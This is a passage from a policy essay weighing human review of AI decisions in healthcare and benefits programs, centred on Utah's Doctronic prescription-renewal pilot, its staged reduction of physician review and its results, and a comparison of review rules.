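Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, has called its system "infinitely safer than a human doctor," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The company's evidence is a study of 500 urgent care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The study measured agreement, so it can't show that the AI is safer than the clinicians. Planning treatment in urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription.

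AI may eventually make many decisions more accurately than the people who review them. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, but then ask people to correct the predictions. If a fair test showed that an AI system was better than people at a particular kind of decision, routine human review would be hard to defend as a way to reduce errors.

A system with a lower average error rate can still seriously harm a small group. Suppose employees get 3% of 100,000 decisions wrong, with the errors spread evenly. An AI system gets only 1% wrong, but 600 of its 1,000 errors occur among 2,000 people with a rare condition. Those people face an error rate of 30%, ten times as high as with employees, while everyone else faces a lower rate than before. The AMA wants payers to publish approval, denial and appeal rates together with patient demographics, which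 could reveal some of these patterns.

A state can test software's accuracy only on questions that have a right answer, such as what a pay stub says. No test can determine how many hours alone are acceptable for a man who can't get out of bed. That is a choice about how much care the state owes him, and officials should have to defend it publicly.

More accurate AI outputs would mainly weaken the case for having a person repeat every decision before the agency acts on it. People would still need specific reasons, a hearing, and someone with the power to correct a mistake.

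### Alternatives to reviewing everything

One alternative is to require review only for unfavorable decisions. The AMA describes 2024 bills in Oklahoma and New York that would have let health plans use AI for favorable decisions but required a physician to review unfavorable ones. Nobody would then check approvals, even of a treatment that could harm the patient.

Scaling the depth of review to the risk can catch some of those approvals, such as risky surgery, if someone sorts the cases correctly.

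Testing before deployment can find faults that affect everyone but may miss unusual cases. Random audits can detect problems that appear later, but they leave most cases unchecked.

Green points out that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask for review. A simple way to request an appeal by phone would help some of them.

### Utah's staged withdrawal

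Another option is to begin with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah planned to do this with Doctronic, which renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system is not allowed to start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The state waived legal requirements that would have prevented the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

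The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward.
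3. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The system must send unclear cases to a physician at every stage, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

The plan has three weaknesses. The list covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and some drugs might never come up before full review ends. Becker's reported that the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication would be reviewed, which would be a stronger safeguard, but the agreement doesn't require this. The agreement also lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score the system must reach. And the reviewing physicians need a Utah license but don't have to be independent of Doctronic.

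Its treatment of responsibility is also odd. A prescription can carry the name of a physician who never dealt with the patient, and the state has agreed not to discipline that physician for relying on the AI. This avoids blaming the physician for errors they had little control over, but patients then learn little from the name on the prescription about who is responsible. They can still sue the company if the system harms them.

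#### Results and current status

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. An outside security test found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

It later released results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes. The figures in Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news article, work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

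| The AI's recommendation | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew: 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Get more information first: 280 | 193 | 87, because they thought it too cautious |

The 65 renewals matter most for deciding whether to withdraw review. In the third stage, a random sample of 5–10% would include only about three to seven of them, and the rest would go to patients without a physician's check. Not all 65 were necessarily dangerous. In its own analyses of early disagreements, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate."

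Physicians objected to the pilot from the start. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the board protested that it had not been consulted. Utah kept the program but removed two drugs from the list.

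According to Origo, a physician still had to approve every Doctronic renewal in October 2026. The pilot therefore provides some evidence about AI with full review, but none yet about what happens when review is withdrawn. The agreement's 12-month term ended late that month. It allows one extension of up to 12 months, but Utah does not appear to have announced whether it granted one.

A newer Utah pilot has some better safeguards. Nolla Health's AI has prescribed acne creams and gels since 5 October 2026. The pilot has full review for the first 100 patients, weekly review afterward for the next 400, and then monthly checks of at least 10%. The company met with the medical board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The pilot covers only eight drugs, so the first 100 patients should give the state more evidence about each one.

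### The same two errors under each rule

Suppose a Medicaid agency's software recommends approving a knee scan that one patient doesn't need and denying physical therapy that another patient needs.

| Rule | Unnecessary scan | Necessary therapy | Who bears the errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | A clinician checks before approval | A clinician checks before denial | Medicaid or the patient, if the clinician misses the error; other patients wait longer |
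| Review adverse decisions only | Nobody checks | A clinician checks before denial | Medicaid pays for the scan; the patient loses therapy if the clinician misses the error |
| Scale review to risk | A brief check or none | A full review | Mostly Medicaid, unless the agency underestimates the risk of the denial |
| Test before deployment | The software approves it | The software denies it | Medicaid and the patient, if the test missed the fault |
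| Audit 5% at random | A 1 in 20 chance of a check after approval | A 1 in 20 chance of a check after denial | Medicaid and the patient in the other 19 cases |
| Rely on appeals | The patient has no reason to appeal | A person checks only if the patient appeals | Medicaid pays for the scan; the patient goes without therapy at least until the appeal |
| Withdraw review in stages | Full review at first, then samples | The same, unless denials keep full review | Later patients face more unreviewed denials than earlier ones |

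A managed care plan could use testing, audits and appeals only to supplement human review of the therapy patient's denial, because the federal rule on denials would still apply. The plan has more freedom over the scan, unless its contract or state law requires a person to approve it.
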